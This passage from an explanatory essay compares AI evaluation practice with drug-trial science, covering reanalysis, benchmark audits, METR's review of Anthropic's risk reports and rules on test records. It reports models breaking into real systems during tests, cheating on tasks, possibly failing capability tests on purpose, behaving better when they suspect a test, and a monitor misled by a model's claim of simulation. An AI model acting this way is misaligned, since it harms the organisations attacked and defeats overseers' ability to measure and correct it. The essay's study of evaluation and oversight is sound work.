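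AISI's lag was much shorter because it was watching the traffic leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute noticed unusual data transfers and, according to OpenAI, contained the activity within about an hour. Traffic monitoring does not depend on what a model writes about its situation, so the model's mistaken belief that it is in a simulation cannot distort the results.

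The behaviour was also far more common in AISI's test, occurring in 10 of 122 runs according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Someone who read 30 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, six of which contained an intrusion, so someone who read 30 of them at random would have had about a 1 in 780 chance of seeing one.

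## How far the pattern carries over to AI evaluations

A drug company must show test results to a regulator and get its approval before selling a drug. Most AI developers need no such approval, and they largely decide for themselves what to test, record and publish. Several researchers want them to adopt practices from medicine. But AI evaluations differ from drug trials, and some of the differences make a missed harm easier to find later, while others make it harder.

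### The case for borrowing from medicine

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, object to developers' reliance on static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard score. These benchmarks are poor predictors of how a product behaves in use. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system. A test without users cannot show whether anyone acts on a chatbot's bad advice.

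They recommend that developers monitor products after release, as happens in medicine. Reports to an American database helped reveal that covid vaccines could cause heart inflammation, which led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. AI developers could likewise use what they learn after release to correct their tests. For example, if monitoring shows that users misunderstand the code a model writes, developers can start testing whether the code is easy to read. Monitoring complements reanalysis because it can find harms that the original tests could not have shown.

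In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, written for Microsoft, Benamouzig and Carpenter put more weight on the regulator's power. A company earns nothing from a new drug until a regulator authorises it, and they credit this rule with sustaining a vast worldwide system of experiments. If they are right, AI developers who copied the methods of drug trials without a regulator that could refuse authorisation would miss the most important part. But the authorities that reviewed rofecoxib and chlorpyrifos acted late even though they had both the data and the power to refuse, so having such a regulator is not enough.

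In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, the physician mxschons points out a limit to the analogy. Drug trials test whether a product hurts the person who takes it, while many people worry more that someone will use AI to hurt others. Medicine has little experience of testing for this kind of misuse.

Others doubt that benchmark scores resemble trial data at all. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that testers favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of what makes real work messy. Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google as evidence that models handle much shorter tasks there than benchmarks suggest. On this view, a benchmark score is a stand-in for performance at real work, as blood sugar is a stand-in for patients' health in a diabetes trial. The objection is much weaker for transcripts of a model's actions, because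 these can record harm directly, as when Anthropic's models broke into real companies during tests.

### Eight differences

The table's last column gives a judgement of how each feature of AI evaluations affects the chance that someone will later find a missed harm, compared with drug trials.

| Feature | Drug trial | AI evaluation | Later discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers record | Doctors' notes from each visit | Often a full transcript of each run | More likely |
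| Control group | Patients on placebo or another drug | An earlier model, a human or nothing; sometimes an edited replay | Less likely, except with replays |
| Pooling | Trials often count the same events | Tests use different tasks and scores | Less likely |
| Changes to the product | The same molecule for decades | New versions every few months | Less likely |
| Time in use | Often decades | Often a year or two | Less likely |
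| Access to the data | Regulators, and now some outside researchers | Mostly at the developer's discretion | Less likely |
| Awareness of the test | Patients know, but cannot choose to avoid a heart attack | A model may recognise a test and act differently | Less likely |
| Who can reread the records | Mostly people | Machines as well as people | More likely |

### Machines that reread transcripts

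Le Noury's team spent about a thousand hours on the records of 93 patients in Study 329, whereas Anthropic used software and its own models to search 481 million transcripts within weeks. METR also used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning before OpenAI released the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review found many cases of cheating, which a score alone could have counted as successes. It also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

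A machine that reads everything will also raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless transcripts, a search of 10 million will produce about 10,000 false alarms. People would need nearly 1,700 hours to check them at ten minutes each. A machine can also repeat one mistake across the whole set, as Anthropic's monitor did when it accepted a model's claim that everything was simulated. Two human readers are less likely to make the same mistake, although the rofecoxib case shows that a whole company can accept a doubtful explanation.

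### Comparisons with earlier models and with people

Replays like those Anthropic ran on its hacking transcripts have an advantage over drug trials because they can run the same case under different conditions, while a doctor can't give one patient both the drug and the placebo at once. But many tests compare a model's abilities with people's, and the human results may come from very few people.

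A prominent example is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. METR had estimated the human time for each task from the average of the successful attempts. If one programmer finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six, that average is two hours, although most programmers would need longer. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outsider's reanalysis of the data, took failed attempts into account, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

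An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 10 hours could actually be about 4 or 23 hours. The estimated speed of progress was much less sensitive. The time it takes for the horizon to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too low by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same.

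The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task difficulty, for example because METR had recruited stronger programmers for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check this and asked METR for the data. AI wrote nearly all the code for the reanalysis, so it also makes this kind of outside check less work.

### Combining different tests

Five trials of a painkiller can all count heart attacks, but two AI tests may share no outcome, because one scores answers to chemistry questions and the other counts finished programming jobs. Weidinger and colleagues add that generative AI has so many possible uses that testers struggle to define what they want to measure, and often settle for something as vague as "general intelligence".

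Analysts can still combine benchmarks into an index of overall ability, such as the research group Epoch AI's. An index can show a trend that no single benchmark shows clearly, but it can also hide a specific harm, much as averaging nine brain dimensions hid the smaller cerebellum in the chlorpyrifos study. Pooling works better for a harm that all testers can define the same way, such as a model contacting a real computer system without permission. One developer can count such events across thousands of tests, but combining counts from several developers would require them to share their records and agree on definitions.

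### Models replaced within months

Mxschons notes that a company that modifies a drug must run new studies to show that the old evidence still applies. But AI developers often apply old results to new versions and to uses they never tested. If a reanalysis took 25 years, as it did for DES, the finding would come long after people had stopped using the model.

A late finding can still matter if a newer model has inherited the fault through similar training. A developer that has kept the old model can also repeat a test on exactly the model it sold, whereas researchers in 1978 could not repeat the Chicago trial on the same women. The developer should run the test many times, because the same instructions can produce different responses.

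### A model that recognises the test

People in a drug trial know they are in one. This may affect how much pain they report, but it will not prevent a heart attack. An AI model may recognise an artificial scenario as a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. It might also deliberately fail a test of dangerous skills. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

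Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of runs when it believes the situation is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluation runs, it will break the rule in only 1.9% of all evaluation runs (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%). The developer will therefore expect a rate of 1.9% in ordinary use, but the actual rate will be about 10%.

A reanalysis can correct this error if the model writes down its suspicions that it is being tested. Out of 1,000 runs, a reviewer would set aside the 900 in which the model suspected a test and find about 10 violations in the other 100. If the model does not write down its suspicions, the reviewer has no direct way to separate the runs using the transcripts.

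Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model takes risks because it believes the situation isn't real. Claude Mythos 5 may be an example, although Anthropic's replays cast doubt on this.

### Why an old failure proves little

The largest difference is in what the tests are designed to measure. A drug trial estimates how often patients on a given dose have heart attacks. A test of dangerous capabilities is meant to find the most that anyone could get a model to do, but testers can try only some of the possible instructions and tools. If users later find better ones, the old result is too low, and reanalysing the transcripts cannot show by how much.

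A model might complete 2 of 100 hacking tasks, then complete 30 a year later when testers give it a tool for checking its own work. The first transcripts accurately record 98 failures. A careful reader might notice in them that the model kept making mistakes it could have caught with such a tool, which would be a good reason to run a new test. But only the new test can show that the model can complete 30 tasks.

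Old successes are much better evidence than old failures. A transcript of a model breaking into a computer shows that the model was able to do so, while a failed attempt shows only that it could not do so in that run, with those instructions and tools. Reanalyzing old capability tests can therefore reveal a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out.

An outsider who tests a model with little computing power may also greatly underestimate what its developer can do with it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as the public does.

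Mxschons suggests treating each attempt to draw out a dangerous skill like a patient in a drug trial. By the rule of three, if 3,000 well-funded teams all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such teams would succeed. At about $1 million per team, the test would cost $3 billion, which mxschons puts at roughly 100 times the cost of a large drug trial. Testing amateurs is more practical. Ruling out a success rate above 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 failed attempts, and an online game that challenges players to trick a chatbot has already had more than a million sessions.

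However, the rule of three is less reassuring here than in medicine. It assumes that future attempts will resemble those in the test, so it fails when someone invents a new technique. Successes can also spread, unlike a drug's rare side effects. If one amateur in 100,000 finds a way to unlock a dangerous skill and publishes the method, that could put the skill within reach of all the others.

New tests can also be hard to run. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills models need for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

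### Publishing results item by item

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) called on researchers to publish a model's result on every test item as well as the overall score. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 medical questions correctly. One makes mistakes on all kinds of questions, while the other gets every question about children's doses wrong. Only the item-level results would show that the second model is dangerous for children. These results are the AI equivalent of participant-level data in medicine.

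As of 2026, AI evaluators are inconsistent about publishing the data behind their results. Stanford University's HELM project, which compares models on many benchmarks, publishes the questions and the models' answers. METR's data were detailed enough for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, though not for every check. Publishing the data also saves outsiders the expense of rerunning the tests. According to Weidinger and colleagues, running HELM once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, even though two companies let the project use their models for free.

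Developers have some good reasons not to publish all their test data. If test questions become public, future models may learn the answers in training, and transcripts of hacking tests could help criminals. A developer could avoid much of this risk by publishing the result for each question under an identifying number and showing the questions themselves only to vetted researchers.

Reviewers can find faults in a benchmark by looking at individual items, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows. The benchmark has 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after people had screened the problems for faults. In February 2026 it reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

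The problems found to be faulty make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI had chosen the ones most likely to be faulty. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower a model's score and prior exposure raises it, so a published score could be too low or too high. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, also found many faulty tasks.

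These faults are measurement errors, and neither audit found that they had harmed anyone. Otherwise they resemble the medical cases. Developers had relied on SWE-bench Verified for about 18 months, and any of them could have compared the rejected solutions with the tests they failed.

### METR's review of Anthropic's July models

METR has repeatedly examined Anthropic's judgements about its own models. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR unredacted samples from earlier tests of its Claude 4 models, along with the internal evidence behind its conclusion that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise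 the public version of the report.

The next risk report, published in August, discussed a threshold that 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development more closely by the time they reach this threshold. The company did not believe its models had reached it.

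Four METR researchers then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But the researchers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public August report "overall understates" how fast development was accelerating.

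Anthropic keeps an index of its models' benchmark scores, adapted from Epoch AI's. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Thezvi points out that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that progress had barely sped up, but the internal models' scores made this hard to maintain. Including those scores affects the conclusion much as including unpublished trials can affect a pooled analysis of a drug.

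Whether the models had crossed the threshold depends partly on what counts. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the threshold covers only AI's contribution and the 80% is right, the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), with a range of 1.4 to 2.4. That range includes the threshold of 2, so "plausible" is a fair description. The figures also describe October, and the July models may have contributed less. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic had also made its threshold definitions more detailed, which leaves more wording open to dispute.

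The index measures progress on well-specified tasks, so Naam's objection applies to it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. That is a reason for caution, though it does not refute a finding about another company.

This case only partly fits the pattern of a harm that existing data could have revealed. Anthropic already had much of the data when it made its judgement, and comparing the slopes of two lines needs no new method. But crossing the threshold is a warning sign rather than a harm, and nobody has confirmed that the July models crossed it.

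Outsiders also cannot repeat METR's analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own research. His second reason is stronger than the usual argument for commercial secrecy, because faster progress elsewhere could increase the risk METR was studying. Still, METR's readers mostly have to trust its judgement, whereas critics of the Study 329 reanalysis could check its coding patient by patient.

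METR takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it free use of their models. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the project. The co-author declined, and METR's updated policy would require someone in that position to step aside. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees. These ties make the missing evidence more of a problem, though they don't show that the findings are biased.

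### Who must keep test records or open them

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested a model and the results, and to give these records to the EU's AI Office on request. The European Commission can also test a model itself. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the documentation must include test logs and signed test reports, and the maker must keep it for ten years. But these high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act gives independent researchers no general right to see any of these records.

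A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets but must keep the redacted information for five years. The law does not require them to hire outside evaluators or publish transcripts.

The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep the records until five years after they withdrew the model. The state then amended the law to follow California's more closely. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

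Companies have also made their own promises. Under its current safety policy, Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months but has promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive outside reviews, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic can change the policy at any time. In 2025 it also promised to preserve its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which would allow someone to test them again. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House that provides for outside auditors.

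The terms of outside access can differ even between two reviews of the same report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not, and it removed nothing. For the November review, METR saw far more data and had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic removed. Anthropic has since said it is giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Mother Jones notes that this kind of access remains at the company's discretion.
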